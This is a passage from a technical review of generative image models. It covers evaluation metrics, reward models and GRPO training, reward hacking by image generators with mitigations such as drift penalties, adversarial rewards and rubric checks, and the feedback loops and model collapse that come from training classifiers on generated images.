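FID is still the most widely reported measure, according to *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which reports precision and recall beside it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists newer alternatives, including CMMD, which does not assume normally distributed features, and distances based on DINOv2. *APEX* (2026) says CMMD ends the dependence on Inception by using CLIP instead. Some researchers now explicitly use different networks for training and grading. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains with three and reports a score from three others.

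These measures agree with human judgement to some extent. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compared a variant of FID with about 1.13 million human judgements of distorted images and found a correlation of about 0.7 across 116 kinds of distortion. But nobody had designed those distortions to improve the score, so the correlation may not hold for a generator trained on that score. FID can also be inaccurate for systems that were not steered. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models on faces compared with human opinion.

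A direct test is to have people judge images and count the mistakes people make. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) uses such an error rate as its reference for automatic measures. It calls human studies ideal but expensive, hard to scale and sensitive to how researchers set them up.

Yang and colleagues ran a human study because they feared that their score, an average over six networks, could be exploited too. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes between pairs of image grids without knowing which system had made each grid. They preferred the generators trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE to the original versions in all three families tested, so the training visibly improved the images. But they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. Each grid showed nine images of one class, and voters judged only how realistic they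 looked, so the study could easily have missed a loss of variety.

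## Learned reward models in text-to-image training

Asking people to compare images is slow and expensive, so developers train networks, called reward models, to predict which images people would choose. A reward model takes an image, usually along with its text prompt, and returns a score. Developers of text-to-image models use this score to steer the generator, much as earlier systems used a classifier's probability.

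To train a reward model, developers show people two images for the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit the score $r$ to the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that training on pairs in this way may ignore how images are distributed overall. Classifiers have the same gap.

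PickScore and HPS, two common reward models, are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices among images. Other systems compute the reward with an object detector or software that reads the text in an image. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned rewards are accurate only on images like those they were trained on, while detectors and text readers measure only one aspect of an image. Both kinds of score are therefore open to classifier exploitation, which researchers in this field call reward hacking. *PAST* (2026) describes the problem as still unresolved.

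A reward model can also pick the best of several finished images, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. Unlike training on the reward, this leaves the generator unchanged.

### One step of group-relative training

Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. These models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* adds fresh noise at each step, so the model tries alternatives and each step has a probability that training can change.

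In one training step, the generator makes a group of $G$ images for the same prompt, and the reward model gives image $i$ a score $R_i$. The image's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training then makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely, by maximising

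$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of step $t$ under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. The clipping removes any benefit from moving this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

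If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give exactly the same advantages, so a difference that no person would notice can have as much influence as a large one. Wang and colleagues list this as a cause of reward hacking. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no signal.

GRPO needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradient, so it works with a detector that counts objects. The evolutionary search that fooled AlexNet also used no gradients, though some researchers have suggested that working without them makes a reward harder to exploit.

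The method can greatly improve the skill it rewards. On GenEval, a test of whether images show the right objects in the right number, colour and position, Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, they raised its accuracy at drawing requested text from 59% to 92%.

### Four rewards tested on Janus-Pro

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares how different rewards affect the same generator. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, for about 3,000 steps in each of four reward settings: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, those two together, and ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight scores during training, including the rewards.

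| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object correctness, match to the prompt | Oversaturated colours, striking but unrealistic backgrounds |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Human preference, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes built around one object, with less variety |
| ORM | Its own score | Human preference, aesthetics, image quality | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
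| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern | Oversaturated colours |

PickScore and two other general scores did not rise consistently in any setting. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

All four settings also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people judged one to be intact and the other to have a visible error. A reward earned one point for scoring the intact image higher and half a point for a tie.

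| Reward or quality score | Intact image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

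The accuracy column does not distinguish near-random choices from ties. HPS never gave a tie, but its choices were close to random. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs and was right in 78% of the rest. In GRPO, a tie neither encourages nor discourages an error. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score, which rate image quality, did worse than chance, so training on either could reward broken objects.

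### Adding a reward for intact images

Hong and colleagues made ArtifactReward by asking an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. An automatic procedure collected the model's mistakes, used them to rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The paper does not state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the labelled images, so the 80% may be too optimistic.

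They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added. The table gives realism and aesthetics scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images. Each arrow shows the change from adding ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
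| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Realism rose in every setting. Aesthetics fell wherever HPS was one of the rewards, probably because the images lost some of their exaggerated colour.

The table's evidence for reward hacking is also mixed. In all four settings without ArtifactReward, GPT-4o rated the smaller model's images as more realistic than the original's. The larger model lost realism only when trained with HPS or Grounding DINO alone. A fall in some scores during training therefore does not prove that the images got worse overall. The benchmark results also come from other models rather than people, and those models may miss the same flaws that ArtifactReward misses.

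### Turning the reward model back into a discriminator

Hong and colleagues kept every reward model frozen. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead updated the reward model while the generator trained, as a GAN does with its discriminator. They tested the method, Adv-GRPO, on Stable Diffusion 3, first with PickScore as the reward.

The method needs reference images that are better than the generator's own. For each prompt, Mao and colleagues took eight from another model, Qwen-Image. If the generated images have a higher average score than the references,

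$$\bar r_{\text{gen}} > \bar r_{\text{ref}}$$

they treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking and update the reward model to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}}))]$$

The reward model's loss is the usual discriminator loss, with reference images in place of real ones. The generator's loss is the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, computed with scores from the current reward model. Training updates only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, at a learning rate 60 times lower than the generator's.

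The trigger provides limited information. Generated images outscored the references throughout the reported training curves, so its condition was always met. The generator may have kept exploiting the reward faster than the updates could correct it. Or PickScore may have underrated the references from the start, since Mao and colleagues had noticed that existing reward models give many good reference images low scores. The trigger also compares only averages, so it would miss an exploit that raises the generated images' scores without lifting their average above the references'.

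A second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. DINOv2 stays frozen, and a small head on top learns to separate references from generated images, much like the heads that Kumari and colleagues added to a GAN. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, 1 - h(x_{\text{ref}}))] + \mathbb{E}[\max(0, 1 + h(x_{\text{gen}}))]$$

where $h$ is the head's score. The loss stops pushing once references score above 1 and generated images below −1. The head scores both the whole image and random patches, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It has no trigger and takes ten training steps for each step of the generator.

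### What the human win rates compare

Expert raters compared pairs of images for 100 prompts in each setting. The two main results, 70.0% and 72.4%, have different baselines and measure different qualities.

| Reward used by Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Judged on | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
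| DINOv2 | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

The 70.0% is the weaker evidence, because training with Flow-GRPO on PickScore had already made image quality worse than the original model's. Adv-GRPO with PickScore did less damage, but Mao and colleagues report that it also lowered image quality somewhat. The DINOv2 version beat the original on image quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt. The difference in quality between Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO with PickScore could not have been seen from PickScore alone, which rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with the former and 22.78 with the latter.

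### The bias of the reference images

Adv-GRPO's reward model learns to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from the generator's. If Qwen-Image's pictures tend to have certain colours or compositions, the generator can raise its reward by copying them, whether or not this makes its pictures better.

Mao and colleagues induced this effect deliberately. When they used anime pictures as references, the generator began to produce images in an anime style, and science fiction references had a similar effect. With only 200 references, the generated images came as close to the references in DINO's features as with the full set.

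The discriminator can also fail to correct errors that appear in the references. Suppose Qwen-Image draws a malformed hand in 5% of its pictures of people. An ideal discriminator would not penalise the generator for drawing malformed hands at the same rate, and would reward it for drawing more of them if its rate were below 5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and an evaluator trained together can settle on shared shortcuts unless something outside the loop corrects them. Here that correction comes from another generator, which raises some of the same concerns as retraining on generated data.

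Imitation does not explain the whole improvement. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 directly on reference images, and raters preferred the DINOv2 version of Adv-GRPO to this model on both aesthetics and quality more than 70% of the time. Repeating the experiment with real photographs as references would help show how much of the remaining gain depends on Qwen-Image's style.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

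The more common remedy is the drift penalty in the GRPO objective. Liu and colleagues trained with and without it. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA, their measure of image quality.

| Training reward | Task score, no penalty | Task score, penalty | DeQA, no penalty | DeQA, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

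For the first two rewards, the penalty prevented most of the loss of quality while barely lowering the task score. With PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures, and adding the penalty preserved the variety. DeQA scores alone are not enough to show that the objects were intact, since DeQA did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing scores in that test, was also higher with the penalty in the GenEval run, at 1.03 against 0.44 without it.

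The price is longer training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts. The best possible generator under the penalty shows why:

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

If the reward is a classifier's $\log p(y \mid x)$, this is the distribution that classifier guidance aims for with a weight of $1/\beta$. The penalty makes an exploit rarer but never removes it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's images has a flaw that raises its reward by 0.2, and the images otherwise score the same. After training, the flaw appears in 0.7% of images with $\beta = 0.1$, 5% with $\beta = 0.05$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.02$.

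The penalty's weight therefore matters, and the best value varies between models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that one model produced good images at a weight of 10, while a smaller one broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight took 32 GPU-hours to test. The difficulty of finding the right weight may explain why Mao and colleagues got much worse results from the penalty than Liu and colleagues did. Mao and colleagues reported a text accuracy of 0.80 with the penalty, compared with 0.91 for Adv-GRPO. *iADD* (2026) also found that the penalty reduced exploitation but limited performance.

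He and colleagues object that the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Their method, GARDO, applies it only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, do. This uses a version of the held-out classifier test during training. But Aesthetic Score scored the flawed image higher in 58% of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so GARDO could easily miss structural errors. GARDO also periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator. This speeds up learning, but the penalty then no longer discourages any exploit already present in the copy.

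Another option is to measure how far the generator drifts from real images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, DDRL, which penalises the generator for giving real images a low probability. DDRL requires a suitable collection of real images throughout training.

### Combining several rewards

An exploit that raises one reward may lower another, so developers often train on a weighted sum of rewards. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

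They then trained on four rewards at once and counted how often an image beat the original model's on all four. With equal weights, this happened for 12.7% of prompts, slightly less than the 13.7% from training on HP alone. The images beat the original on HPS for 83% of prompts but on CLIP for only 47%, which suggests the generator mostly raised whichever reward was easiest to raise. Three other sets of weights did little better, and each required another training run.

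Ba and colleagues argue that using the same target score for all prompts is part of the problem. Some prompts cannot reach scores as high as others without exploiting the rewards, so training them towards the same target encourages exploits. Their method generates 50 images per prompt, keeps those that no other image beats on every reward, and trains towards the scores of these images. They use GPT-4o to detect signs of collapse and drop unreliable rewards during training. The share of images that improved on all four rewards rose to 17.1%, and people preferred the results to those of a weighted sum in 80% of comparisons.

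The preparation took about 12% of the total training time. The method still depends on GPT-4o detecting a problem and on at least some of the rewards being reliable. Combining rewards cannot correct an error that all of them miss. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together, its images had structural errors that neither reward detected.

### Checking images against a list of questions

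Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, add explicit checks to the preference score. They trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion weights. With this reward alone, the score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The generator increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

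They therefore had a language model turn each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt, such as whether a mandala is symmetrical. During training, a vision-language model answers the questions for every image. If the answer to "Is there a mandala?" is no, the answers to all questions about its features also count as no. A second list of questions checks for additions that nobody requested, but only for the 31% of prompts that leave little room for invention.

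Gemini compared the results with the original model's images on 1,000 prompts. The best version trained on preference alone won 50.7% of comparisons. Adding the first list raised this to 58.9%, and adding both lists raised it to 64.2%. Training only on the first list gave a win rate of 36.6%, so the checks do not replace the preference score.

After examining 205 failures, Ban and colleagues found two remaining exploits: garbled text, and photographic realism in pictures meant to be drawings. They added a detector for each. If a detector finds its exploit, the preference score $z$ becomes

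$$\bar z = z - \max(z, 0)$$

The veto lowers a score of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Passing the detector's check doesn't raise the reward. The win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward.

Even with the veto, the detectors did not improve on the 64.2% win rate achieved without them. Averaging the weights of the two trained models did, raising the win rate to 66.0%. In blind comparisons by users of the Arena website, the averaged model scored 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The margins of error were 13 and 14 points.

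This approach needs more than 200,000 prepared questions, a 27-billion-parameter judge that runs throughout training, and 32 GPUs for FLUX.2-dev. Someone also has to find an exploit before writing a detector for it. Nobody checked the first list of questions by hand, and Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed. When they applied the method to a second generator, Ideogram 4, training damaged its ability to draw text, and they had to add another reward to protect it.

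## Training the next classifier on generated images

A generator can pass on the errors it picks up from a frozen classifier or reward model when its images help train another classifier. Developers train on generated images because labelling photographs is slow and expensive, many photographs are private, and a generator can supply any number of labelled images. The harm depends mainly on how many real images stay in the training set and how well the generated ones are checked.

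### The cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with a classifier trained on real photographs. A developer who wants more images of boats uses it either to steer a generator towards a high "boat" score or to pick the highest-scoring images from a large batch. Each of these images enters a training set with the label "boat", because it was generated or chosen to score highly for that label. The next classifier is trained on this set, perhaps with some real photographs mixed in, and then used to steer the generator, which closes the loop.

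Suppose the first classifier treats water as evidence of a boat, and some of the steered images show only water. If the next classifier mistakes empty water for a boat as often as the first did, the loop has repeated the error; if it does so more often, the loop has amplified it. The loop can also remove images that would have corrected the error. Photographs of empty lakes and of boats on trailers both count against treating water as evidence of a boat. A developer who replaces real photographs with generated ones loses some of these, and selecting generated images by the first classifier's score tends to discard boats on trailers too.

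In the earlier example with two numbers and log-odds of $2x + 10u$, the loop can turn an accident of training into a real pattern in the generated images. Suppose steering leaves $x$ unchanged but gives $u$ an average of +0.2 in generated images of class +1 and −0.2 in those of class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class. Then $u$ does predict the label in these images, and the exact log-odds are $2x + 40u$, so the next classifier learns to weight $u$ four times as heavily as the previous one did.

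Mixing in real images would not correct this. In ordinary training, an image's influence on the coefficient of $u$ is proportional to its value of $u$, which is zero for every real image. The usual accuracy test would also miss the change. Images with unusual values of $u$ and labels that people had checked, like those in the 2014 retraining on fooling images, could correct it.

### A simple model of inherited error

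For errors that real images can contradict, a simple recursion shows how the share of real data matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. Let $r$ be the share of real images in each training set, $e$ the error that real data alone would produce, and $g$ the factor by which the loop multiplies an error it inherits. The error after the next round is

$$e_{t+1} = r\,e + (1-r)\,g\,e_t$$

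The table starts from an error of 5%.

| Real share r | Factor g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.25% | 7.19% | 7.89% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.00% | 9.40% | 12.28% | keeps growing |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75% | 3.44% | 3.36% | 3.33% |

If $(1-r)g$ is below 1, the error settles at $re/(1-(1-r)g)$. With $g = 1.5$, it settles only if more than a third of the data is real. With only a fifth real, the formula for each round's error gives more than 100% in round 13, so it must stop applying before then. At $g = 1$, the loop repeats the error without amplifying it. If $g$ is below 1, something in the loop, such as a good filter, removes errors faster than training adds them.

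The model is weak because it uses a single constant $g$. A real loop has a different factor for each kind of error, and each factor can change from round to round.

### Data feedback loops

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed and tested a loop of this kind in which the images are real and only the labels come from a model. In their example, some people tag their photographs by hand and others accept tags from a photo-tagging system. The developers later collect all these photographs from the internet to train the system's next version.

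Even the most accurate classifier can amplify an imbalance in its training data. Suppose a set of photographs shows healthcare workers, with nothing visible to distinguish doctors from nurses, and two thirds are labeled "nurse". The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many new photographs as there were originally, the share of "nurse" labels in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time instead of 67%.

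In the formal version, each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, such as the share of people labelled female. They call a training method uniformly faithful with error $\delta$ if the model's bias always stays within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, however the same images are labelled. If this holds, and $\delta$ does not grow as the data grows, the model's expected bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

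$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To derive the bound, let $r = m/(m+k)$ be the share of new labels that come from people, and suppose that after many rounds the training data overstates the bias by $b$. The human labels do not overstate the bias, and the model's labels overstate it by $b + \delta$, so $b = (1-r)(b+\delta)$. Solving this gives the bound, $b + \delta = \delta/r$. It is finite for any positive $r$ because each round adds at most a fixed amount to the error, whereas the recursion above multiplies it.

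The bound was informative in only one of the two image experiments. That experiment used small pictures in ten classes, generated once in advance, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier called dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

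The second experiment used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In the activities where women were the majority, 70% of the people in the data were labelled female, but the first model labelled 90% female. With $\delta$ at about 20 points, even the smaller bound, $2\delta$, allows the female share to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, it reached 95% when the model supplied half the new labels and 97% when it supplied four fifths. In the activities where men were the majority, the predictions became more male at the same time.

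Taori and Hashimoto attribute the difference to whether a model behaves as if it were sampling labels in their original proportions. Some classifiers that fit their training data exactly do this, even though they always output the most likely label. A test with a language model supports the explanation. When the model generated output by searching for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. When it sampled its words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the model lowered the final average under search to 0.8, but the model then repeated more of its training text.

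Steering breaks both of the proof's main assumptions, so the bound gives no guarantee for a loop that uses steered images. Steering changes the mix of images, which must stay the same for the proof to hold. It also favours the images the classifier is surest about instead of sampling in proportion.

### Accuracy lost on GAN images

Generated images can be poor training data even when no classifier steers the generator. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist* (2019), Besnier, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,000 BigGAN images covering ten ImageNet classes. It correctly classified 70.6% of real test photographs, compared with 88.4% for the same network trained on real photographs. They cite an earlier study by Ravuri and Vinyals that found a 27.9% drop in accuracy on all 1,000 classes. Besnier and colleagues suspected that random GAN images have too little variety and tried three remedies.

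| Training on BigGAN images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of random images | 70.6% |
| Fixed set with harder images | 73.6% |
| Fixed set, with internal averages adjusted to real images | 76.4% |
| Half the images replaced after every pass | 78.6% |
| All three remedies | 85.6% |
| Replacement and adjustment, trained ten times longer | 88.8% |

The "harder images" come from changing the latent code to lower the score of whichever label the current classifier rates highest, which makes the classifier unsure about them. The label still comes from the generator's input. Besnier and colleagues kept the size of the latent code fixed so that the image would stay plausible. This kind of steering improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, so a classifier in the loop can help when images are steered toward its weaknesses instead of toward the usual high scores.

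The last row does not show that GAN images are as good as photographs. That classifier was trained on nearly ten million different images, compared with 13,000 real ones for the other classifier, and the adjustment used real photographs without their labels. Its lead of 0.4 points amounts to only two photographs in a test set of 500.

### Faces that the generator leaves out

Missing variety is most serious when it removes a group that was already small. In *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), Jain, Olmo and colleagues collected 17,245 portraits of engineering professors at American universities and trained two GANs on them, the early DCGAN and the later ProGAN. People then judged a sample of real portraits and 150 images from each GAN.

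| | Real portraits | DCGAN | ProGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly feminine features | 20% | 6.67% | no significant fall |
| Non-white skin colour | 24% | 1.33% | 11.33% |

Only two of the 150 DCGAN faces counted as non-white. The samples are small, but the drops shown as percentages are too large to be due to chance. The raters also agreed less about the non-white faces from both GANs, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign of lower image quality.

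Neither GAN had a classifier steering it, so the loss of non-white faces came from ordinary GAN training. Jain and colleagues did not train a classifier on the generated faces. But a training set with equal numbers of real portraits and DCGAN faces would be about 13% non-white, down from 24% for the real portraits alone, and the generated half would have almost no examples to correct a classifier's mistakes about non-white faces.

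### Newer generators are not always better teachers

These problems may not shrink as generators improve. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers generated 100,000 images from each model, covering 200 ImageNet classes, and trained classifiers only on those images. When the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained on the newer models' images generally performed worse on real photographs, even though the newer models followed prompts better.

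They also trained object detectors on some of the images. The table gives average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Source of the training images | Release | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | February 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 6.5 |
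| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 3.1 |

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found two main causes. Many newer models draw a narrow range of attractive images for a short prompt, and generated images reproduce fine texture less faithfully than overall shape. Part of the texture problem comes from the component that converts between pixels and the compressed form these generators work in. When they trained classifiers on real photographs that had only been passed through Stable Diffusion 1.5's version of this component, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. For classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

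Prompting the generator with detailed captions of real photographs restored much of the variety but little of the texture. This method also requires real photographs to caption, which a developer who wants to avoid collecting them may not have.

The most worrying result for a closed loop is that classifiers trained on the generated images did badly on real photographs, even though classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly well. A classifier that checks whether each image matches its label can therefore accept nearly all of a training set that is too narrow to teach another classifier to recognise the class.

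A test on generated images can be misleading too. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) that if real images lie outside the range of the generated ones, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong on real ones. No amount of generated data can rule this out, because it doesn't show how the classifier behaves outside that range.

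Odunlami and colleagues then built a classifier that does well on generated images but fails on real ones. They used four current generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from detailed captions, giving 32,200 images. They trained the classifier on these images with correct labels and on real photographs with deliberately wrong labels. This produced an error of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce this classifier. Among 90 network designs trained normally on generated images, those with lower error on generated test images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The researchers therefore treat testing on generated images as a rough guide and recommend a final check on real data.

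### Repeating the cycle

Most of these experiments train on generated images only once. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeated the process with diffusion models that took a class label as input. They trained each new model from scratch on labelled images generated by the previous one, with no new real data. On handwritten digits, the images became repetitive but stayed recognisable. On a small subset of ImageNet, most of the objects were unrecognisable within five rounds, and the images eventually became simple textures or blobs of colour.

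The FID between consecutive rounds fell quickly and then levelled off, and so did the growth in FID between the generated images and the originals. The loop became stable only after the images had lost most of their meaning, so small changes between rounds are not evidence that a loop is working well.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) adds a frozen classifier to a similar loop. The researchers first trained the generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then retrained it on its own images, filtered by the classifier's confidence, regardless of the label. The classifier labeled 92.39% of test photographs correctly. The filter did not target any class, but some classes became more common because the classifier was more confident about them. Adding real images to each round made the class shares more stable,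 and the average confidence still rose.

A simplified calculation shows how a small preference can build up. Suppose two equally common classes have average confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and the filter multiplies an image's frequency by $e^{5c}$, where $c$ is the average confidence for its class. The ratio of the favoured class to the other then grows by a factor of $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ each round, and after ten rounds the favoured class makes up 92% of the images. If half of each training set is real and balanced, the favoured class's share of the training set settles at about 56%.

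This experiment retrains the generator and leaves the classifier fixed. In a full closed loop, the next classifier would also learn from the unbalanced images and might become even more confident about the favoured class. Updating the classifier helps only if the new labels or reference images are better than its own judgements, as with the reward model that Mao and colleagues updated during training.

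### When checking the images prevents decline

Filtering can also stop the decline, if the filter adds information that the generator lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out a condition for this. Model collapse is a common name for the drop in quality when models train on generated data. Let $p$ be the share of generated examples with a wrong label. A verifier, which is any person or model that decides which examples to keep, keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

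$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues proved that, for simple linear classifiers with unlimited data, the next classifier matches the best possible one if the share of wrong labels is below this threshold, and learns the exact opposite if it is above. With no filter, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a verifier can make many mistakes and still be good enough. In the recursion above, where the error is small, the same verifier would cut the inherited error to about a third, reducing a factor of 1.5 to roughly 0.5.

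This assumes that $\psi$ stays low on the images the generator makes. Steering by the verifier's own score can raise $\psi$ until it equals $\phi$, which makes the filter useless. Wrong labels may also be concentrated in one kind of image. If a tenth of the "boat" images are mislabelled and all of those show empty water, most labels are correct overall, but the empty-water images have no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that treating generated data as data with noisy labels ignores how real generators go wrong.

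Feng and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics and text. A network that computed the eigenvalues of small matrices did worse when retrained on ten million of its own unchecked answers, but its accuracy nearly doubled when an exact check removed the wrong ones. In a news summarisation test, the language model Llama-2 chose better training examples from its own summaries than the stronger Llama-3 did, so a model that is better at a task is not necessarily a better judge of another model's work.

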